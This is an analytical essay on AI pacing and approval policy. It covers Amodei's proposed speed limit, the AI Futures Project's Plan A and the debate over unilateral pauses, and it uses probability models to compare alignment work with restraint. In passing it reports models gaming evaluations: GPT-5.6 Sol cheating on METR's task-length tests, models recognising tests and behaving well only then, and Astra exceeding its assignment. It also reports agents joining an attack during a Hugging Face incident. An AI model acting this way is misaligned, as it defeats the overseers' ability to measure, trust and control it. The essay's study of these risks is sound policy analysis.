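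Even measuring ability has become difficult. METR tried to estimate the length of coding tasks GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. The model cheated so often that the estimate ranged from about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure to over 270 if it counted as success, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR did not consider either figure robust. If a rule had required approval above, say, 100 hours, it would have been unclear whether the model needed approval.

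Small changes in a test can matter as much. In the British institute's simulations, Astra went beyond its assignment far less often when researchers told it that anything not listed was out of bounds. Careful users could benefit from giving similar instructions, but a regulator would have to decide which version of the instructions to judge the model by.

### How much a passed test is worth

An approval rule depends on its test catching dangerous models, which is harder when models can recognise tests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of new models are dangerous, the test catches 80% of those, and safe models always pass. Of every 100 models, 80 safe ones and 4 dangerous ones pass, so a model that passes has a 4 in 84 (4.8%) chance of being dangerous.

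Now suppose that half of the dangerous models can recognise any test and behave well during it. All 10 of those pass, and so do 2 of the other 10.

| Tests passed | Chance that the model is dangerous if none can recognise tests | If half of the dangerous ones can |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| One | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| Three | 0.2% | 11.2% |

A regulator who required the risk to be below 5% might approve a model after a single passed test, even though the true risk was 13%. More tests help a great deal if their errors are independent, but very little if one ability lets a model defeat them all. The results would look the same in both cases, so a long report listing dozens of passed tests may be much weaker evidence than it appears.

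OpenAI tries to keep models from recognizing tests by making the tests resemble ordinary work. Its method, which it calls deployment simulation, takes real conversations with an earlier model and has the new model respond instead. For Sol, on coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees, this predicted that about one task in 400 would include an action that a reasonable user would strongly object to. The method is well suited to finding common faults but less useful for faults that a model would show only in rare situations, such as a real chance to escape, because past conversations contain few such situations.

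### Amodei's proposals for pacing

The events of the summer also led Amodei to propose outside checks and a slower pace. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he changed his mind because AI has been speeding up its own development and because the Hugging Face incident showed what a misaligned group of agents might do. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents involved joined the attack, according to La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* (2026). The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with similar goals could take over computers across the whole internet.

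Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now, he argues, researchers could learn a great deal from existing models, given time. This fits the view that alignment research needs capable models, but it also implies that existing models are capable enough to justify stopping to study them.

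The September essay proposes three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators such as METR nearly the same access as employees, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that letting others watch is different from slowing down, and that any real slowdown in the plan depends on somebody else. The second step, for example, requires the US government to exempt the companies from competition law. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in a similar position. According to The Business Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026), he told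 staff that the company might pace its development, perhaps with other laboratories, but that some of them might refuse.

Evaluators are still important, because no agreement about pace will last unless companies can check that others are keeping it. Mowshowitz observes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has yet given evaluators all the access an employee has, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Amodei had promised not to remove findings merely because they were unfavourable, but Anthropic still removed most of the key evidence from METR's report on the company's acceleration. Even if both sides mean well, the public may not see the evidence that approval would depend on.

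### A speed limit on self-improvement

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, is more specific. It proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

Under the proposed speed limit, a company that trains a model that advances the frontier could not use it to develop more capable models for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version that exempts safety work, so its alignment researchers can use a new model before its capability researchers can.

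Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each generation of models takes 120 days to develop, and that automation later cuts this to 10. If nobody made progress towards the next generation during the wait, the number of generations a year would be:

| Development time | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
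| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 days | 37 | 15 | 3.7 |

A two-week wait slows development by about 10% in the first case and by more than half in the second. The faster AI improves itself, the more the wait slows it. But people and older models would keep working during the wait, so the real effect would be smaller. Two weeks is also very little time to study a new model.

A fixed wait does not require evidence of safety, because it ends regardless of what people find. The power to extend it would turn Amodei's speed limit into an approval rule. The agency holding that power would therefore be crucial, and the essay's critics concentrate on it. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei explains how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would control it. Le Pogam also expects large companies with many lawyers to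 shape the rules in their own favour.

Mowshowitz supports most of the proposals but doubts that audits and tests would have any force, since a company could write a risk report that met only the letter of the law. Mowshowitz also points out that Amodei promises to stop if he comes to believe that Anthropic cannot build AI safely, but does not explain how he would find out.

Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which its policy did not require. The company says that no incident prompted the delay and that it will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress. It used the time partly to find and fix over 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The delay gives Anthropic more time but provides no assurance about other companies. Google,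 for example, had released four new models since mid-October.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The most ambitious proposal of this kind is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. It begins with the US and Chinese governments agreeing to slow down AI development, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

During the first stage, governments hold back algorithmic progress while computing power continues to grow, so AI improves mainly through larger data centres. This is almost the reverse of MIRI's draft treaty, which caps the computing power used for training. Inspectors can count chips more easily than ideas, which should help governments advance in measured steps. But anyone who discovers a much better algorithm will have far more chips to run it on. Some readers therefore prefer a variant that restricts the supply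 of chips and lets algorithms improve. One of them thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

In the next stage, developers pause at a high level of capability, use AI systems for alignment research, and must make their ideas public. One reader argued instead for penalties for spreading knowledge that could make AI more capable. The AI Futures Project replied that such secrecy would probably make it harder for the public to assess AI risks and safety cases. This suggests that permission to continue would depend partly on arguments that outsiders could check, which is a better safeguard than a company's private judgement.

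On one reader's interpretation, Plan A is based on the assumption that the treaty will eventually collapse, so the slowdown is useful only to the extent that it lets alignment research get ahead. If so, governments cannot keep refusing permission indefinitely while alignment remains unsolved, and the plan is more a long delay than a true approval rule. In the model of a pause used earlier, ten extra years remove 63% of the remaining risk if a is 0.1 but only 10% if a is 0.01.

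The scenario also contains a shorter alternative, Plan S, which readers describe as an attempt to gain more than 25 years. The AI Futures Project calls it a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A, but leaves its ending ambiguous. People might use the extra decades to develop open-source lie detectors and ways to monitor AI projects without invading privacy, or they might come to accept that developers should bear the burden of proof. Plan S is a reasonable choice for someone who expects alignment to be very hard, but it leaves open what people should do if nobody can make a convincing safety case after those decades.

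### Approving one step at a time

Carlsmith wants restraint to continue at each new level of capability, which makes it more like a series of approvals than a single halt. Each approval requires evidence about only one somewhat more capable system, whereas ending a general halt may require evidence that AI development is safe all the way to superintelligence. People can also use what they learned from the last system when deciding whether to approve the next.

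Small steps can still be dangerous because individually acceptable risks add up. If a regulator approves ten steps that each carry a 2% chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about 18%. A sensible rule would therefore limit the total risk as well as the risk of each step. A step may also be larger than planned if a model suddenly improves at several things at once.

When the evidence is inconclusive, whether development continues depends on who bears the burden of proof. Almost every model in Anthropic's zone of ambiguity will go ahead if a regulator has to show that it is dangerous before refusing it, and almost none will if the developer has to show that it is safe. The second rule could halt development permanently if the required proof is impossible, which is part of Carlsmith's complaint about people who would wait for a formal proof of safety.

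OpenAI's internal monitoring has a rule of this kind that works fairly well on a small scale. When an alert suggests that a model may be crossing a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, according to Help Net Security. This is practical because the pause is short and an investigation will probably settle the question. Stopping development of a company's next model is far more expensive, and nobody knows how long the investigation would take.

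Inconclusive evidence is therefore a good reason to wait if waiting is likely to produce better evidence. In the earlier example, a model that had passed one test had a 13% chance of being dangerous. Suppose a year's work produced a second test that no model could recognise as a test and that caught 80% of the dangerous ones. If the developer released only models that passed it, the risk would fall to 2.9%. That reduction of about 10 percentage points is well above the 0.1 to 1 point a year that Carlsmith thinks would justify delay. If nobody knew how to build such a test, the case for waiting would depend on the hope that someone would find a way.

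A regulator can also give partial permission. It could let a company train a smaller version first, or use a new model for safety research but not for capability research. Both steps let people learn while limiting what a dangerous model could do. But a model that recognises a trial period may behave well until the trial ends, so a clean record would be stronger evidence against unintended mistakes than against hidden goals.

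Regulators could do more about that problem by checking how well a developer's tests find faults. Before accepting the developer's evidence, they could have an independent team secretly plant faults in copies of the model, including a tendency to behave well whenever it recognises an evaluation, and see how many the developer finds. A clean result on the real model would be weak evidence of safety if the developer had missed most of the planted faults, and stronger evidence if it had found nearly all of them. Even then, faults that arise naturally may be harder to find than faults that people know how to plant.

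## How to divide effort between alignment and restraint

A government can link alignment and restraint in one rule, but the people who work on them usually have to choose between them by judging where a little more effort would lower the risk most. A researcher has one career, a funder has a limited budget, and a campaigner can ask the public for only so much.

### The next unit of effort

Alignment could be more important than restraint overall and still be a worse use of the next million dollars, for instance if the best alignment projects already have enough money. So it is more useful to compare how much additional effort on each would reduce risk.

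Let q be the chance that restraint holds, P₁ the risk of catastrophe if it holds, and P₂ the risk if it fails. One more unit of alignment work lowers the risk by x₁ if restraint holds and by x₂ if it fails. One more unit of work on restraint raises q by y. Then

value of alignment work = qx₁ + (1 − q)x₂

value of restraint work = y(P₂ − P₁)

The value of restraint work depends on how much the work could raise q, not directly on q itself. Someone who thinks a treaty has only a 5% chance may still have good reason to work on it if that could raise the chance to 6%, while someone who thinks a treaty is likely may have little reason to if it would happen anyway.

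A small funder should give all its money to either alignment or restraint, whichever would do more good. A funder large enough to affect the whole field should also favor the better option, but only until the best remaining projects on each side are equally good, which usually means funding both. A movement can therefore be right to support both even though most of its members should each put everything into one.

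P₂ is easy to misjudge. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a forum post, argues that people should compare an international halt with what would happen by default without one, not with an optimistic case in which the United States spends its whole lead on safety. That seems right, but a funder also has to allow for the chance that a halt is badly run, which raises P₁.

People may also hold restraint to a stricter standard than alignment. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* complains that alignment researchers are eager to put enormous effort into very hard technical problems, while discussion of slowing AI down tends to stop once difficulties come up.

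### Restraint almost alone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want governments to stop the development of superintelligence. They set out their case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their position rests on three premises:

1. Alignment requires hitting a very precise target on the first try, because a failed attempt with a superintelligence leaves nobody to make a second.
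2. AI systems can't do the research for people, since they would miss something essential.
3. So more alignment work will achieve very little before someone builds a superintelligence.

If the premises are true, x₂ is close to zero and P₂ is close to 100%. In *Seth Herd's Shortform*, Seth Herd, who writes about alignment, puts the institute's estimate of doom at about 99% and says the institute knows that a shutdown is unlikely too. Working toward a shutdown can still make sense. Suppose a lasting halt would lower the risk from 99% to 10%. Raising the chance of a halt by one percentage point would then lower the overall risk by about 0.9 percentage points, which is more than any alignment project could achieve.

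Yudkowsky and Soares also don't expect companies to cooperate. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, on their book's website, warns people in government that a plan that needs Sam Altman's agreement is probably the wrong one.

Other researchers dispute the second premise most. Herd thinks people could correct an AI system as it becomes more intelligent, and that the system could help with its own alignment. A commenter asked why a process that produces a system able to solve extremely difficult problems would not immediately produce a much smarter one too. If it would, there is hardly any time when the system is both useful and safe.

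### Restraint together with serious technical work

Carlsmith accepts much of the case for restraint. If humanity can survive only by slowing down, then people who reject restraint in effect have no plan for surviving. People who would give up technical work face a similar objection, because they have no plan for surviving if restraint fails.

Carlsmith therefore wants serious effort on both, even if alignment turns out to be hard. The technical work should concentrate on making automated alignment researchers safe. On restraint, Carlsmith especially emphasizes "building the brakes", which means making sure people could slow development if they got stronger evidence that they needed to. That ability is useful to someone undecided about a pause, so work on it may attract support that a campaign for an immediate halt would not.

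This position depends on two premises: that alignment work has some value even when time is short, and that restraint is uncertain enough, and carries enough risk of its own, that nobody should rely on it entirely. Both premises are fairly modest, but they don't settle how much effort should go to alignment and how much to restraint.

### Keeping careful companies in the race

In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander (2026) sorts the options into two groups. Plan A is a global pause, preferably for decades. Plan C applies if nobody achieves that and the race continues. Under Plan C, the leading companies, if they take alignment seriously, agree among themselves to pause for as long as their joint lead over everyone else lasts. They spend that time on alignment research with systems on the brink of superintelligence, then release one they hope is aligned just before a careless rival catches up.

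In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander calls Plan C dangerous and says he would much prefer Plan A. He also mentions that he wrote some of the AI Futures Project's scenario. But he complains that campaigners are now damaging Plan C for very small gains to Plan A, or for none. Plan A needs public awareness, educated politicians and ways to verify a treaty, while Plan C needs careful companies with a long lead, good alignment teams and the willingness to stop when the time comes. If those companies drop out or lose their most worried staff, Plan C gets worse.

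In terms of the marginal rule, a company that stops might raise q, the chance of global restraint, by y but also raise P₂ by z, because the companies still racing are less careful. Suppose q is 10%, P₂ is 30% and P₁ is 9%. A stop that raised q by one percentage point would be worthwhile only if z was below about a quarter of a point. This trade-off is real, but Alexander's argument holds only if the careful company is much safer than its rivals and unlikely to start a wider pause by stopping.

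He also needs the company to stop when the time comes. Anthropic's safety policy already contains a promise of this kind. OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is less reassuring. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), it released GPT-6 Astra even though outside testers couldn't tell whether the model was safe. A company close to building superintelligence would face far more pressure to continue.

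### Stopping alone and warning the public

SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Alexander coined the name for a view he attacks, and he attributes three claims to its supporters:

- A company that takes alignment seriously must stop, even if it expects the others to go on racing.
- Its employees should quit, including those who work on alignment and those who think their company is better than its competitors.
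- A country that takes alignment seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if it expects other countries to continue.

He adds that supporters have no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway.

In a long reply, Mowshowitz lists the beliefs that would support such a view: that alignment is very unlikely to succeed under Plan C, that racing to superintelligence is wrong in itself, that racing uses up valuable time, and that resignations help raise awareness. He thinks the last three are largely right and is unsure about the first.

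The belief that racing is wrong in itself doesn't fit the marginal rule. Someone who refuses to help build something that might kill everyone is following a moral constraint, which still applies when there is evidence that somebody else will build it. Carlsmith recognises this as one reason a company might drop out of the race. Another is that it wants to act as it hopes everyone in its position would act.

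Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) develops that second reason against Plan C. Buterin recalls Alexander's own distinction between weapons that work better for people who are right, such as logical argument, and weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Racing is the second kind, because every company and country can tell itself "We are the good guys, so we should get there first," and if they all act on that, the result is the race that everyone fears.

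This is a serious objection to Plan C as a public principle. It is weaker as advice to a company already in the lead, which still has to consider what its rivals will do if it stops. But a company's belief that it is careful is poor evidence that it is, and Buterin is right that Plan C gives the company a strong incentive to believe it.

### Did Alexander describe his opponents fairly?

As Mowshowitz summarises the essay, Alexander thinks the rationalist and effective altruist communities, where much of the concern about AI risk began, have reached a consensus in favour of SURA. Mowshowitz flatly denies this. He says that even a weak version of SURA, with some kind of fallback, is a minority position there, and that the full version is rare.

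In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) says that Alexander chose the weakest version of a unilateral pause and admitted this deep in his essay. In Irving's version, a company stops training more capable models, defines the pause in whatever way suits its own teams, and moves the staff to alignment and products. It resumes training if nobody else pauses. This would shorten the company's lead but not eliminate it, so z would be much smaller.

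Irving also disputes that a company could more easily make a conditional promise to pause if its rivals do. To keep that promise, the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing and why, which companies rarely do. This is a good point, but Irving's own plan needs a similar judgement later, when the company decides whether its pause has persuaded anyone. Irving's plan still has the advantage that the company will already have paused by then.

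Mowshowitz accepts much of Alexander's argument. Its strongest point, in Mowshowitz's view, is that the world as a whole should prepare for failure because a global pause may well not happen. But it doesn't follow that each person or group should work on both plans. Mowshowitz agrees that SURA would damage Plan C if everyone followed it, but one more resignation has a much smaller effect than the departure of every worried employee. Mowshowitz expects reasonable versions of SURA to help both plans at the margin, while admitting that the direction of the effect on Plan C is unclear.

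In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Alexander gives a really good version of Plan C a better than 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka finds it "extremely wild" to expect a company to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Alexander explains that he puts the overall chance of doom at 25%, and that a world with a really good Plan C would be much better than the one he expects, so its risk should be a little less than half as high.

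The 90% figure therefore assumes that the plan goes very well. A funder also needs to know how likely that is, and Mowshowitz is pessimistic. Companies might carry out a workable method badly, or people might use aligned systems in ways that still end in disaster. Alexander's numbers suggest that improving Plan C could be worth a lot, because he sees a wide gap between the race he expects and a well-run one. But they don't show that keeping worried people at the leading companies is enough to close that gap.

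### The exchange between Herd and cousin_it

Four weeks after Alexander's essay, Herd and a writer who uses the name cousin_it published *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (2026), a debate on the closely related question of where people should put their money and effort. They exchanged statements in private and revised them until both were ready to publish. They say that each persuaded the other on many points and that their positions converged a lot. Because they published the final pair of statements, readers can see where the two ended up more clearly than what changed their minds.

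In an earlier *Shortform*, Herd based the choice mainly on how hard alignment is. If it is very hard, Herd thought, people must shut AI development down or probably die, and if it is easier, they should mostly work on alignment. A commenter objected that the chance of doom is only one consideration. One person could think that doom is likely and that government involvement would make it likelier, while another could think doom unlikely and still want governments to end the race because that would be even safer.

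The fullest account of the final statements outside the post itself is Barlark's *Two Authors Debated Alignment Versus Slowdown and Then Agreed on Several Points* (2026), a satirical summary by an AI model, so some details may be wrong. According to Barlark, cousin_it thinks people undervalue activism to slow AI down and should move some money towards it, because AI companies move faster than society can respond. As a precedent, cousin_it cites Ralph Nader, whose campaigns made cars safer although he never worked on car technology.

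Herd's final statement is less sweeping than the *Shortform*. It holds that broad arguments can't decide the matter because so much depends on the particular project. It includes simple mathematical models and a spreadsheet where readers can enter their own estimates.

The exchange also covers whether some alignment work does harm by hiding evidence of misalignment. If researchers fix every visible fault, the public sees fewer warning signs and becomes less cautious. But leaving faults in place until the last minute would be reckless, because no one could see how close disaster was. Companies can give the public the same warning with less danger by publishing the faults they find and then fixing them. OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 alarmed many people without anyone deliberately leaving a model broken.

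The post suggests that ideally under 5% of alignment staff at AI companies would quit in public protest, along with a larger share of capabilities staff. The figure is a guess, but the reasoning is sensible. A few resignations draw attention to the danger, but if every worried employee left, only the optimists would remain to decide what was safe. Capabilities researchers who quit also take their skills out of the AI race.

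Herd and cousin_it recommend urgent work on alignment, on restraint, and on better models for deciding between them. Their position is similar to Carlsmith's, but they pay more attention to which projects and people are involved.

### Money and people

Herd and cousin_it say that alignment and restraint both already receive substantial effort, but few figures divide the field this way. Large budgets often combine safety with other causes. OpenAI's charitable foundation, for example, said it expected to invest at least $1 billion within a year in curing diseases, the economic effects of AI, "AI resilience" and community programmes. Mowshowitz, in *AI #161 Part 2*, complains that health is a good cause but not the one the foundation exists for. Even the resilience money may not all count as alignment, since it could include helping society withstand AI's effects.

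Alignment clearly has more paid staff than restraint, because AI companies employ alignment researchers and sell products that depend on their work. The time that OpenAI staff spend on safety has also grown quickly. Advocates of alignment have mostly worked by taking jobs at companies, in government and at think tanks, an approach that Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls an "inside game".

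Protests for restraint have been small. In March 2026, one outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, writing for the campaign group PauseAI, call movement-building a high-value and badly neglected way to reduce the risk. They have an obvious interest in saying so, and the movement may be small partly because it is hard to enlarge.

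Reaching people online seems to be easier. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, but 1.6 million for a single paid collaboration, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. An episode of the popular science show SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million. Additional effort here brings a very large return in views, but how many views it takes to change a law is unknown.

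### Whether more effort can make restraint likelier

80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* argues that public pressure could help stop the AI race. Large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but few of them treat it as one of their most important concerns. If AI risk became the US government's top priority, the government could stop the race with little difficulty, because so few experts and chip factories are involved. Campaigners would then need to make an existing opinion more urgent, which is easier than creating a new one.

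Turning concern into priority is the weak point, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is a useful test of it. Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that Coxon left before the stock options vested and that the posts announcing the resignation drew more than 100 million views. Soon afterwards, the company leaders called for a slowdown. Mowshowitz treats such resignations as obviously effective.

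Resignations clearly raise awareness. But the US government still rejected a slowdown, and the first dramatic resignation probably attracts more attention than the tenth. People can also speak up without leaving. Evan Hubinger, who is responsible for making Anthropic's systems safe, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than one in ten, according to *Making AI safer is not impossible* in the Hindustan Times. His warning was striking partly because he was still in the job.

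Campaigners' mistakes can also lower the chance of restraint. Carlsmith worries that badly run efforts will cause a backlash or turn AI safety into a partisan cause. In April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and the man police arrested had posted in PauseAI's online forum. PauseAI condemned the attack, but opponents can use such incidents to discredit peaceful campaigners. Katja Grace is less worried about involving the public. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she argues that stopping AI too little would be vastly worse than stopping it too much, so even clumsy regulation is likely to err in the safer direction. Her argument holds for rules that slow everyone down but is less convincing for rules that slow only the most careful developers.

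### Whether safety staff improve a company

Alexander's plan and much of the case for working at an AI company assume that careful people make the company safer, and that a careful company leads other companies to improve. Amodei calls the second effect a "race to the top". He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

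Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but points out that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence. If the industry's best practices are still badly inadequate, spreading them does not justify a faster race. A company could also set an example from second place. This is awkward for Amodei, because it implies that the benefit of being careful does not depend on being in front. It is less of a problem for Alexander, whose plan requires the lead itself.

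The effect of a particular employee is easier to think about. Someone who can stop a bad release, or who works on tests that the company has to publish, has influence that an outside campaigner would struggle to match, and so has much more reason to stay than someone whose work mainly makes the product more pleasant to use. People who share Casper's view that alignment itself may do harm would see even good work inside a company as a reason against staying.

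### A researcher with two job offers

Suppose a researcher can either join an alignment team at an AI company or work for an organisation that prepares ways to verify a treaty. The researcher guesses that a career in alignment would lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 in a million if restraint fails and by 15 in a million if it holds, since there would be more time to use the results. A career in treaty verification would raise the chance that restraint holds by 30 in a million. These numbers are invented, but even a reduction of 10 in a million in the chance that everyone dies would save 80,000 lives in expectation.

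Suppose q is 10%. In the earlier model of a five-year pause, the risk is 30.3% if restraint fails and 8.7% if it holds. The alignment job is then worth 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.5 in a million, and the treaty job is worth 30 × (0.303 − 0.087) = 6.5 in a million, so the researcher should choose alignment. The table shows the results of changing one belief at a time.

| Belief | Alignment job | Treaty job | Better choice |
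|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimates | 10.5 | 6.5 | Alignment |
| Restraint has a 50% chance instead of 10% | 12.5 | 6.5 | Alignment |
| The researcher could move the chance of restraint twice as much | 10.5 | 13.0 | Treaty |
| Another person would do half of the alignment work anyway | 5.3 | 6.5 | Treaty |
| Alignment research is a quarter as effective | 2.6 | 3.6 | Treaty |
| The alignment job makes restraint less likely, by 25 in a million | 5.1 | 6.5 | Treaty |

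Becoming much more optimistic about restraint doesn't change the decision, and even slightly strengthens the case for alignment. The decision depends instead on how much this researcher could change the chance of restraint, which people often overlook when they argue about whether a pause is realistic. That depends on the researcher's skills, so an expert in chip security and a specialist in training methods could agree about everything else and rightly take different jobs.

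Pessimism about alignment research lowers the value of both jobs, but the alignment job loses value faster, and the choice flips to the treaty job when research is about half as effective as the researcher first thought. If research achieved nothing, the treaty job would be worth taking only if it could lead to a much longer halt or to a different way of making AI safe. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares need a lasting halt.

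Few people can estimate that effectiveness to within a factor of two. Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Others looked at much the same evidence and remained nearly certain of doom.

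According to Barlark, Herd's top priority is to find out whether today's alignment results predict anything about superhuman systems. People currently judge this mostly by feel. A researcher could develop an alignment method on weaker models, record a prediction of how well it will work on the next generation, and check the prediction when that generation arrives. Repeatedly accurate predictions would be a reason to move people and money towards alignment, and repeatedly inaccurate ones towards restraint.
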